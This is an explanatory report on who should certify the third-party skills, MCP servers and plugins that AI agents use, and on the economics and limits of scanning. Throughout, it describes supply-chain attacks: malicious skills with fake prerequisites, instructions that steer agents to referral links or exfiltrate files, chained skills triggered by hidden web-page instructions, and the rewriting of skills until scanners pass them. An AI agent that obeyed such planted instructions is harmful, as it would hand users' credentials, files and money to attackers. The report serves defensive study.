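# Who should certify the third-party tools and plugins that AI agents depend on

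## What agent tools are, how they do harm, and what a certificate is for

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and makes payments, often with nobody checking each step. Much of what an agent can do comes from tools, meaning any components by outside authors that the agent can use. People find tools in online directories and install them much as they install phone apps. Once installed, a tool usually has the agent's access to the user's files, accounts and money. Certification means that someone other than the author tests the tool against a standard and tells users the result. There is no settled answer on who should certify agent tools or who should pay for it.

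### Servers, skills and plugins

An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of operations, such as searching a mailbox or adding a calendar entry, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the protocol in November 2024. Its *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) presents MCP as a way to connect assistants to other software without custom integrations. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that linking M applications to N tools used to take up to M × N separate integrations, which a shared protocol makes unnecessary. Each operation has a name and defined parameters, and the agent uses it by supplying values for those parameters. A server can run remotely on its author's machines, or locally with the user's own access to the computer.

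A skill is much easier to write, because anyone who can describe a procedure in ordinary language can do it. The format's official site, Agent Skills, defines a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and written instructions for a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which covers all 48,682 skills on the directory ClawHub in March 2026, found executable code in only 44.3% of them and nothing but text in the rest.

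A plugin bundles servers, skills or both into one package for a particular agent product. One example is *RADAAR*, a social-media plugin listed on ClawHub. The user installs it with one command and pastes in an API key, which is a password for software. The agent can then perform 94 more operations, including scheduling posts and sending messages, and the plugin forwards all of them to an MCP server that its author runs.

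The word "plugin" earlier referred to ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024. These ran entirely on their developers' servers, could do only what a published list of operations allowed, and had to pass a review before they appeared in the store. Li and colleagues use them as the baseline for assessing later tools. MCP and the skill format were both introduced without a compulsory review.

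### From author to agent

Li and colleagues use a skill called pdf-processing as their example. Its author writes a description (it extracts text and tables from PDF files), adds instructions for running a small script, and uploads the folder to a skill directory. In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. A user who needs help with PDFs finds the listing, installs the skill and approves it once.

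From then on, the agent decides when to use the skill. At startup it loads the name and description of every installed skill. When the user asks for something involving a PDF, the model judges from the description whether the skill applies, and if so it reads the full instructions and follows them. It runs the script from the command line and reads only the output, not the code.

None of these steps limits the skill to PDFs. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in which the user approves a description, but the skill can then do anything the agent can, in every later session, even if its author rewrites the instructions. Some agent products offer isolation modes that narrow this access. The format does not require them, so the same skill may run in a closed environment on one product and with the user's full access on another.

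### Kinds of harm

Malicious code is the most familiar danger. The security company Koi (2026) found an example in a skill for searching Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The search function appeared to be real, but about 180 lines into the program, one line fetched commands from a stranger's server and ran them. Anyone who used the search gave that stranger control of the machine.

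A tool can do harm through text alone, because the agent acts on what it reads. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) therefore separates a "code channel" from an "instruction channel". Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill called money-radar that offered advice on banks and brokers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its text told the agent to fetch a product list from a website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links in that list. Users received paid placements presented as expert advice, and the skill's author could change them at any time.

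Text and code can also do harm together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a presentation-editing skill whose instructions require a "backup" step. The step runs a script that uploads the user's file to an outside server. Backups are a normal request and many honest scripts upload files, so only someone who reads both the instructions and the script, and checks where the file goes, would notice the theft.

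Excessive permissions are dangerous even when the author means well, because a mistake or hijacking can then affect more than the task required. A skill's author can use an optional field to list the operations the skill needs. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this list, but the company's kit for building other agents ignores it. A skill whose author requested few permissions may therefore run with whatever permissions the host application allows.

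Unintentional security flaws come from carelessness. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) lists unsafe command execution and passwords left in the code as common flaws, and links them to publishing quickly generated code without a security model. Suppose a file-conversion script pastes each file name into a system command without checking it. An outsider can then send the user a file whose name contains a command, and the script will run that command. A scan of 42,447 skills, cited by Li and colleagues, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. That figure includes patterns such as data exfiltration, so it does not separate careless authors from dishonest ones.

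Finally, a harmless tool can become harmful later. In June 2026 researchers at Air Security submitted a skill to an open-source collection, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The skill's own files contained nothing harmful, but they pointed the agent to a web page for documentation. The researchers controlled that page and added their payload to it after the skill was accepted. According to Li and colleagues, this gave the researchers control of more than 26,000 agents. A tool can also become harmful through a change of owner, a stolen account or an update to other software it relies on.

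### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and became very popular in early 2026. ClawHub is its public directory of skills. In late January, Oren Yomtov of Koi, with help from his OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

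The skills looked professional. The prerequisites section of their documentation told users to install a helper program before using the skill. On Windows the helper was a trojan that records keystrokes. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, documents, chat sessions, the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The attackers seem to have been after cryptocurrency, since 111 of the skills posed as crypto tools and 34 as Polymarket bots. Another 57 offered help with YouTube videos, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch people who mistyped it.

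By 2 February, VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, had traced 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub account. No antivirus engine flagged one of them, "Yahoo Finance", because the package contained almost no code. The malware was in a separate download that the instructions required.

Counts of the campaign's malicious skills vary with the date and with who counted. Li and colleagues report that the security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. Koi counted 824 on 16 February, in a directory that had grown past 10,700. For someone choosing a skill, the share matters more than the total, and it fell as the directory grew, from 12% to just under 8% between Koi's two counts. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills, a little under 1%, among 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on 20 April. The true number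 may be higher, because they reviewed by hand only the 2,473 skills their own scanner had flagged. An earlier study, cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026), confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills from public directories, or 0.16%.

ClawHub's operators responded with automatic scanning. OpenClaw announced that every newly published skill would go to VirusTotal, where a language model reads the whole package. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, attaches warnings to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also has all active skills rescanned daily. OpenClaw warned users in the announcement that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

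Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub's scanning had not blocked. Two of them repeated the fake-prerequisite trick with a new password stealer, and one exploited a gap in how scanners handle files. The other two were money-radar and a skill that drew agents' cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for a token scheme. A server from the original campaign was still distributing malware more than three months after its exposure. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

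Most of the known malicious skills did disappear from the directory, but slowly. When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, they could still identify only 23 of their 627 malicious skills there, each labelled malicious or suspicious. But 354 of the 627 came from an account that VirusTotal had named on 2 February, and those were still in the April collection, although ClawHub may have blocked their download by then.

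Other directories had the same problem. A campaign on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations during July. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers had cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported that a fake copy of a popular coding skill was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

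### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

A skill is mostly readable text, so a careful user could in principle inspect it before installing it, but there is little else to go on. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied 65,175 ClawHub listings in June 2026 and found that 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Download counts are also unreliable, since the ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs. Alarming capabilities don't set harmful skills apart either, because most useful skills are meant to do things like run system commands or use the network. Xiong and Zhang found signs of such privileged access in 85.06% of the skills they could read.

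Reading the text closely is only of limited help. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes skills as only partly verifiable before use, whereas a plain tool has a defined interface that a user can check in advance. Buyers may not learn much from using a skill, either. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga in which a skill posing as a testing utility sent out a developer's entire codebase and left the audit log empty.

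The economist George Akerlof described what happens to such a market in a 1970 paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'", using used cars as his example. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $4,000 and $3,000. If half the cars are good and buyers cannot tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left. Once buyers realise this, the price drops to $4,000 or less. Good cars go unsold, even though both buyers and owners would have gained from the sales.

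When a tool is free its price cannot fall, and what gives way is the willingness to install. Let p be the share of malicious tools, b the value of a good tool to the user, and L the loss from a malicious one. Picking a tool at random is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × b > p × L,

that is, if the loss is smaller than (1 − p)/p times the benefit. With Koi's first count that ratio is about 7, and with Zhao and colleagues' count it is about 105. Real users do not pick at random, so these are rough guides. Still, a person with savings in a cryptocurrency wallet on the same computer should turn down an unknown video summariser at either figure. Careful users stay away, then, and the honest author loses them along with the crook. An author who spends a week on security gains nothing by it if nobody can see the work.

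Akerlof listed remedies including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A large software company that publishes a plugin has a reputation to lose, and buyers can reasonably rely on that. An unknown author has no reputation to protect, and in early 2026 a dishonest one whose name was discredited on ClawHub could start again with a new account after about a week.

A certificate can give buyers a reason to trust an unknown author, as a brand does for a large company. It also changes what buyers infer about tools without one. Suppose the test is cheap, accurate and well known. Authors of the best tools take it, so buyers conclude that the uncertified tools are worse than the average before certification. Authors of the next-best tools then have a reason to take it too, and this continues until only those who would fail go without. Economists call this process unravelling. If it runs to completion,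 buyers can infer that a tool without a certificate would fail the test.

Buyers often can't tell much from a missing certificate. If the fee is more than a hobbyist can afford, good tools go uncertified along with bad ones, and buyers who have never heard of the certificate infer nothing from its absence. A missing result can also have an innocent explanation. Unit 42 found that until mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of two closely related malicious skills and returned no verdict on the other. Users could not tell whether the second scan was late, had failed or had found something.

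### The jobs inside "certifying"

"Certifying" a tool covers several jobs, and one body need not do them all. ClawHub's arrangements in 2026 already spread them about.

| Job | What it settles | On ClawHub in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | What a tool must do, or must not do, to pass | Benign, suspicious and malicious verdicts; OpenClaw's announcement cites no written standard behind them |
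| Testing | Whether this tool meets the standard | VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, with NVIDIA's tool announced in June |
| Issuing the result | What buyers get to see | ClawHub, on each skill's page |
| Accrediting the tester | Whether the tester is competent and honest | OpenClaw chose VirusTotal itself; its announcement mentions no outside body |
| Enforcing at installation | What happens to a tool that fails | ClawHub blocks malicious skills and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning |

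Other divisions are possible. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, maintains the skill format and would be a natural choice to write a security standard. Its specification currently covers what an author may declare about a skill but not what an agent must do with that declaration. Buyers can also handle testing and enforcement without the directory's help. Koi, for instance, offers a skill called Clawdex that checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones before installation and also checks those already installed.

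Scan results most easily fall short on enforcement, because a skill is a folder that users copy. Li and colleagues report that after the July campaign on skills.sh, the hosting platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of being notified. The copies on users' machines kept running. Revocation, which means withdrawing a certificate in a way that reaches those copies, would require a channel from the certifier to the agent, and the skill format does not define one.

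## What a test can establish, and how long the result stays true

A certifier has to judge from a limited inspection whether a tool is malicious. The miss rate is the share of malicious tools that its test passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tools that the test flags. Judging a test requires both rates, since a scanner that flagged every tool would have a miss rate of zero. Even a correct result applies only to the version tested, and authors can change most agent tools at any time.

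### Methods of testing

The test that takes the least computing uses fixed rules. A program searches a tool's files for patterns that its developers consider dangerous, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. ClawHub's own rule engine needs about a twentieth of a second per skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, a November 2026 comparison of six scanners, found that this engine blocked none of the harmless skills but only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Another rule-based scanner, skillscan-security, caught 85% of the malicious skills but flagged half of the harmless ones. Rules match wording regardless of its purpose, and one mistook an ordinary function declaration for code that generates and runs other code. Rules also do badly against attacks written as prose instructions. The rules in Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of one set of these attacks.

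A malware reputation check compares a tool with known threats. VirusTotal runs the tool's files through about 70 antivirus engines and checks the web addresses in them against lists of malicious ones. This works well when an attacker bundles malware that somebody has already reported. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious. The check cannot recognise new malware or a harmful instruction to the agent. It also does not cover files that the user downloads later, which is why no engine flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill.

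A language model can read a tool's instructions and code together and assess whether its behaviour suits its stated purpose. Adding one to Cisco's scanner raised its catch rate on the prose attacks from 7.5% to 96.8%. Results depend heavily on the model used. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner made by Tencent, caught 73% of the malicious skills in one set from public directories with Qwen3.6, and under 10% with DeepSeek-V4. Even with Qwen3.6, its verdict changed for 64% of the skills in that set across three identical runs. An attacker could therefore resubmit an unchanged skill until it passed. Long instructions can also escape the model's review. In 39 of the 66 cases where both the rules and the model in Cisco's scanner missed the attack, the instructions were over the size limit and never reached the model.

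Testers can also run a tool on a closed-off computer with decoy files and accounts and record what it reads, runs and sends. This catches harm that appears only during use, including harm from anything the tool downloads. Koc and colleagues consider it the most accurate signal but too resource-intensive to use easily on a whole directory. Testing a live server can also uncover carelessness when its code is not public. In July 2026, Padilla sent test requests to 414 internet-facing MCP servers and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including some that would make a server run database commands hidden in ordinary input (*Exposed by Design*, 2026).

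A malicious author can prepare for such a test by writing code that stays inactive until a certain date, or until a document contains a certain word. Some leaks are hard to notice even while they happen. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a text-recognition tool that kept a salary sheet from an earlier task and added it to its next request to the text-recognition service, which it was allowed to contact. They ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts where a tool may send data. The defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial but never stopped the hidden leak, which a tester who recorded only destinations would also have missed.

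Human reviewers can weigh intent and context, but they are slow and do not always agree. The earlier study confirmed 157 malicious skills in public directories. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reviewed the same 157 by hand and classed 95 as malicious, 34 as harmless and 28 as risky or suspicious. Reviewers can also judge only what they are shown, which is how Air Security's skill passed its review in June.

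### How accurate the scanners are

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* covers four scanners that directories use and two that volunteers maintain. The researchers ran them on skills from seven datasets, with three language models where a scanner needed one. The abstract gives the total as 1,147 skills, but the paper's counts of 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills add up to 1,477.

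With Qwen3.6, Cisco's skill-scanner missed 4.9% of the malicious skills, the lowest miss rate, but flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Skill-vetter, a set of written review instructions for a coding agent, had the best balance between misses and false alarms, though no directory had adopted it. With Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Switching it to GPT-5.4 lowered the miss rate to 5.4% but raised the false-alarm rate to 30.8% and the cost of a scan from about a tenth of a cent to 51 cents.

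Most false alarms came from treating a sensitive action as a hostile one. Access to passwords, keys or local files accounted for 36% of the findings the researchers examined. For example, scanners blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent its API key to the ClawCall service. That service had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login. Another 19% concerned code that an outsider might exploit, but an outsider's input could reach the risky operation in only about 1% of those cases.

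Rule-based scanners missed attacks mostly because they failed to detect them. In between 64% and 90% of their misses, scanners with a language model detected the attack but let the skill through, because they rated the danger too low or dismissed it on a second look. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses, the agent recognised the malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill contained no code to carry them out. This is a serious mistake because agents can act on text alone.

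Some of these errors are easy to correct. The researchers added two short passages to skill-vetter's instructions and tested the revised version on 300 new skills from one benchmark, half of them malicious. With GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9 and misses from 11 to 6. A small edit can therefore change a certifier's error rates, so published figures need a date and a version number.

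The ClawHub dataset shows how often scanners agree. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, collected the latest versions of 67,453 public skills on 31 May 2026, with results from three scanners. VirusTotal flagged 7.8% of the skills, a set of fixed rules flagged 6.6%, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour, flagged 48.7%. More than half of all skills had at least one flag, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three.

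The scanners' results differ partly because they look for different things. SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the skills that ClawHub classed as suspicious but only 14 of the 206 it classed as malicious. VirusTotal did much better on the malicious ones. If ClawHub blocked only skills that all three scanners flagged, it would stop at most 14 of those 206. If it blocked every skill with any flag, it would lose more than half of its listings. If sellers could choose their own scanner, most would easily find one that passed their skill.

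The dataset can't be used to determine which scanner was right, because its labels are automated too. GPT-5.5, a language model, gave the final verdict on 99.6% of the skills, using the scanner results and information about each skill's origin. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206 skills judged malicious. The malicious label also covers more than harm to the user. It was applied to a browser tool that openly offers to get past websites' bot checks, which may be exactly what the person installing it wants. Another certifier could reasonably pass that tool, so buyers need to know which standard a certifier applied.

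### What the error rates mean for a whole directory

A miss rate of 4.9% sounds good, but in a directory where malicious tools are rare, most of the flagged tools will be harmless. Take 100,000 tools of which 0.3% are malicious, the share in the ClawHub dataset. That makes 300 malicious tools and 99,700 harmless ones. With the error rates from the six-scanner comparison, the results would be roughly these:

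| Test | Malicious tools caught | Malicious tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Flagged tools that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 285 | 15 | 17,700 | 1 in 63 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 279 | 21 | 6,300 | 1 in 24 |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 284 | 16 | 30,700 | 1 in 109 |

A pass is still useful to buyers. There are about 330 harmless tools for every malicious one before the test, and about 5,600 among the tools that skill-scanner passes. By the rule in the previous section, installing a tool picked at random from those that pass makes sense if the possible loss is less than about 5,600 times the benefit, which is true of many everyday uses.

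Handling the flagged tools is the harder problem. If the certifier rejects every tool that skill-scanner flags, it will shut out more than 17,000 honest authors to stop 285 dishonest ones. If a person instead spends fifteen minutes checking each flagged tool, the review will take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Using skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 cuts the review to about 1,600 hours but misses six more malicious tools. A certifier with few human reviewers might sensibly choose skill-vetter despite its higher miss rate.

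Scanners will probably do worse in a real directory than they did in the study. Only 243 of the study's 886 malicious skills came from public directories. Researchers had made the other 643 for benchmarks, often by repeating a limited set of attack patterns, and scanners tended to do better on those. On a harder benchmark, which the study's researchers had kept out of their analysis of errors, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed an average of 109 of the 154 malicious skills, or 71%.

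False alarms may also be more common, because the researchers left out skills that were neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless. ClawHub's automated review classed 37.8% of the directory as suspicious. SkillSpector had a false-alarm rate between 7% and 22% on the study's harmless skills, but it issued warnings against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Even if one skill in eight were malicious, as in Koi's first count, most of those warnings would be about non-malicious skills.

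A test on a fixed sample also doesn't account for attackers who adapt. All six scanners in the study are open source, so an attacker can run them privately and rewrite a malicious skill until it passes. At a tenth of a cent per scan, a thousand attempts cost about a dollar. The miss rate for skills rewritten this way could be far higher than 5 or 7%.

### Tools that are harmless alone and harmful together

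An agent often uses several tools for one task and passes data between them. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill and a debugging skill written by different authors. The backup skill copies the user's login keys into a recovery archive in a shared folder. The debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public website, because its author assumed they would only be diagnostic logs. Each skill does what its author intended. But if the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page, it can be made to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which publishes the keys.

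Gandhi and colleagues looked for such combinations among 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular skill repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found two and demonstrated working attacks on both. In one, a skill that retrieves old conversations could supply private text to another that posts to the workplace messaging service Slack. Attackers can also look for combinations on purpose. Gandhi and colleagues describe an attack method, CompoSkill, that chains together marketplace skills that have each passed a safety audit. Scanners that check one skill at a time, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, failed to block many of the chains.

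A certifier could not realistically test every combination of skills in advance. The 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset form about 2.3 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more. But someone with 20 skills installed who wants to add another has only 20 new pairs to check. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that does this by tracing which files, settings and messages the skills share. On a benchmark of 1,325 sets of skills, it caught 99.6% of the harmful sets. A certificate for a single tool cannot cover this check because the scanner has to know what else the user has installed, so the check belongs in the agent or with the employer who manages it.

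### Why results expire

Developers update their tools often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions, an average of 18 each. By the latest version, developers had changed 32.5% of the operations in the servers' first versions and removed another 22.1%. Nothing suggests that many of these changes were malicious, but a review of the first versions would now match less than half of the operations it covered.

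With a remote server, the reviewer may never have had the right code, because the author can run something other than what is in the public repository. The agent cannot detect this. Metere (2026) explains in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that the agent learns which operations are available from the server itself and typically accepts later changes to that list. A server can therefore offer harmless operations during a review and different ones the next day.

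Servers also disappear. In Liu and colleagues' weekly checks of servers on one hosting platform, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Padilla, who searched much more widely, found that 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed in one round were gone three days later. A missing server does no harm by itself, but someone may be able to take over its address.

The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), written by the security company OX Security, surveyed 15,465 public MCP servers from five directories, on 5,095 distinct hostnames. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led to a server. Six were on lapsed domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server, and a certificate tied to the address would then apply to a stranger's server. The survey also found that 0.45%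 of the hostnames went through services for putting a personal computer online, so these servers were probably running in somebody's home. OX Security sells protection against such risks, but its finding about the six domains is modest and easy to check.

Someone can take control of a tool even when no domain has lapsed. *Plugin4Shell* (2026), by AIR, the company that ran the June experiment, reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the takeover of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Some directories make this harder. The official MCP Registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a verified domain, so an outsider cannot simply claim an abandoned name. This doesn't help if the outsider gains control of the account or domain.

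### How much of the time a certificate is current

A simple formula shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a tool changes λ times a month on average, at random moments, and the certifier tests it every T months. The chance that the tool is still unchanged t months after a test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole period between two tests gives the share of time during which the certificate describes the current version:

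(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a tool changes once a month, then with yearly tests its certificate describes the current version for about one month of the year on average, or 8% of the time. Monthly tests raise that share to 63% and weekly tests to about 89%.

Real tools do not all change at the same rate. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the official MCP Registry for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed, but three-quarters of the entries never changed, and the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. If a certifier tested every entry once in those 89 days and used the average rate in the formula, it would expect its certificates to be current 56% of the time. Treating three-quarters of the entries as fixed and the rest as changing at four times the average rate gives about 80% overall, but only 19% for the entries that do change.

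Testing every tool at the same interval would therefore mean testing most of them more often than necessary and some far too rarely. A certifier could instead use age as a guide, testing new tools often and older ones less. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week, the rate of change fell by about two-thirds by the tenth week. However, Bharti measured only changes to the registry's listings, and a server's behaviour can change while its listing stays the same.

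The formula also has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. It treats every change as important, although most updates are harmless, and it assumes that changes come at random, although a dishonest author can choose when to make them. Someone who replaces a tool's code the day after it passes a monthly test has almost a month before the next test.

### Keeping the certificate tied to the tool

Version pinning is the most direct remedy. The directory records a hash of the reviewed version, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change at all, and the agent installs only the version that matches. MCP has no such check built in. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists this as a weakness because an attacker can alter a server after a security team has approved it, and the agent will keep trusting it.

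Pinning works only if the agent compares the fingerprints. In September 2026, Air Security announced a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in four widely used coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The user did not have to click on anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September and Microsoft had not. Google had decided against a fix because it was retiring the Gemini CLI.

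The directories had correctly reviewed and pinned each plugin. AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, argues that no marketplace could have fully fixed the flaw, because the missing check was inside the agent. That argument is sound regardless of AIR's interest in making it. An outside certifier depends on the agent's maker in the same way, and it would need to test how the agent installs tools as well as the tools themselves.

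Even when pinning works, it does not cover a web page that the tool consults or a server on the author's machine. It also delays security fixes, because a user who stays on the reviewed version does not get them until somebody has reviewed the new one.

A digital signature proves who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show what the code does. The text-recognition tool that leaked the salary sheet had a valid signature. Signatures are more useful when the certifier signs too, because the agent can then confirm that the version it is about to install is the one that passed. ClawHub had proposed this by May 2026 but had not introduced it.

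Other designs limit the damage when a certificate turns out to be wrong. Metere describes a system in which the user's side keeps its own list of permitted operations for each server. An agent with access to a Gmail server might be able to search mail and write drafts but not delete anything, whatever the server offers later. Aun and colleagues restrict the data instead. Each time the agent uses a tool, the system runs temporary copies of it, and a copy that can contact an outside service receives only the data that service may have. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs. Both methods help against tools that have changed since their last test, but someone still has to decide what each tool may do and what data it may have.

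Re-testing after every update closes much of the gap that the formula describes. Bharti recommends re-checking a listing whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue. For the official registry, this would have meant re-checking about 39 changed descriptions a day, plus about 2,700 checks a day for a weekly sweep or 630 for a monthly one. Giving priority to the servers that changed most in the past works less well. A certifier able to re-check 5% of servers this way would have caught only about a fifth of the later description changes among servers it already knew, and none among new arrivals.

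The scanner also has to work from current data. Bharti compared 18,543 verdicts from his own scanner with the live registry and found that 747 applied to text that was no longer in it. About half of these were out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

Revocation covers the cases that these measures miss. The agent can check that a certificate is still valid before each use, but this adds a delay and fails when the certifier's service is down. Alternatively, the certifier can issue certificates that last only a few days, so that a bad one expires unless it is renewed. Metere's system lets signing keys expire but leaves revoking an individual server's certificate to future work.

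With short-lived certificates, a user can keep trusting a tool for at most the certificate's lifetime after the tool is exposed as unsafe, provided that the agent refuses to run tools whose certificates have expired. The certifier can renew the certificate of a skill or local server without another full test if its hash is the same and it loads nothing from outside. For a remote server, the certifier has no files to compare, so it must test the live service again at every renewal.

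## Who pays for certification, and what the payer gets

Testing costs money for as long as people use a tool, because each update calls for another test. Automatic scanning costs much less than human review. At a tenth of a cent per scan, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 could check 100,000 tools for about $100. Human review of the tools it flagged would take about 1,600 hours, or $160,000 at $100 an hour, and reviewers would have to repeat some of that work after every round of updates. Whoever pays has some influence over what the certifier tests and publishes.

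### The possible payers

Older markets have tried most of the possible arrangements. Except for ClawHub, the examples below come from *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economic research.

| Payer | What it wants from the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | A pass to show to buyers | Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them |
| Buyer | Warnings about bad products, suited to the buyer's own use | Readers pay for *Consumer Reports*, which began in 1936 |
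| Platform | A catalogue that users trust and that still offers plenty of tools | ClawHub sends every new skill to a scanner |
| Insurer | Fewer and smaller claims | US fire insurers founded the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 |
| Public body | Protection for people who would not pay for a test themselves | Local health boards inspect restaurants |

Whoever founds a certifier need not pay for its tests. Fire insurers set up UL's forerunner because they paid for fire losses, but the new organization charged a fee for each test. Insurers would have a similar reason to support testing agent tools only if they covered the losses those tools cause. Public money for certification can come from general taxes or from a compulsory levy on an industry, such as the companies that sell agents.

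### How a certifier can charge for revealing nothing

A certifier that sellers pay may earn most by revealing very little, as Lizzeri showed in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999). Suppose tool quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only sellers know the quality of their own tools, so buyers pay whatever quality they expect. A single certifier can test tools at no cost. It charges 0.5 and passes everyone who pays.

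A certified tool then sells for 0.5, the average quality. Buyers assume an uncertified tool is of the worst quality and pay nothing for it. A seller with quality 0.9 and a seller with quality 0.1 therefore each get 0.5 with the certificate and 0 without it, so both are just willing to pay the fee. Buyers have no reason to revise their low opinion of uncertified tools, because every seller except the very worst has a certificate. The certifier collects the entire value of the market, and buyers know no more about the quality of each tool than they did before.

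The certifier would earn much less if it published exact results for a flat fee, because sellers of poor tools would not pay. The most profitable fee would be 0.25, which the half of sellers with the better tools would pay. The rest would sell uncertified at a price of 0.25, equal to their average quality. The certifier would earn an average of 0.125 per seller, a quarter of what it earns by passing everyone.

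The flat fee is part of the reason the results are vague. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier free to charge according to the result could publish exact qualities and earn just as much. It would charge 0.9 for a certificate of quality 0.9, and 0.1 for one of 0.1. But a fee that rises with the result also rewards exaggeration, and after the 2008 financial crisis US reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit ratings. Such a rule may reduce exaggeration, but it gives a monopoly certifier a reason to publish vaguer results.

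Lizzeri's result rests on strong assumptions. Quesada and Peyrache's *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, which extends his model, lists two: sellers have no other way to signal quality, and the certifier can credibly commit to a rule about what it will disclose. Buyers must also think the worst of any tool without a certificate. In the simple version above, every tool finds a buyer even without certification, so the certifier only moves money from sellers to itself. Where good sellers would leave rather than accept an average price, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's example, the certifier has to reveal enough to keep them in the market. More generally, Lizzeri finds that a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

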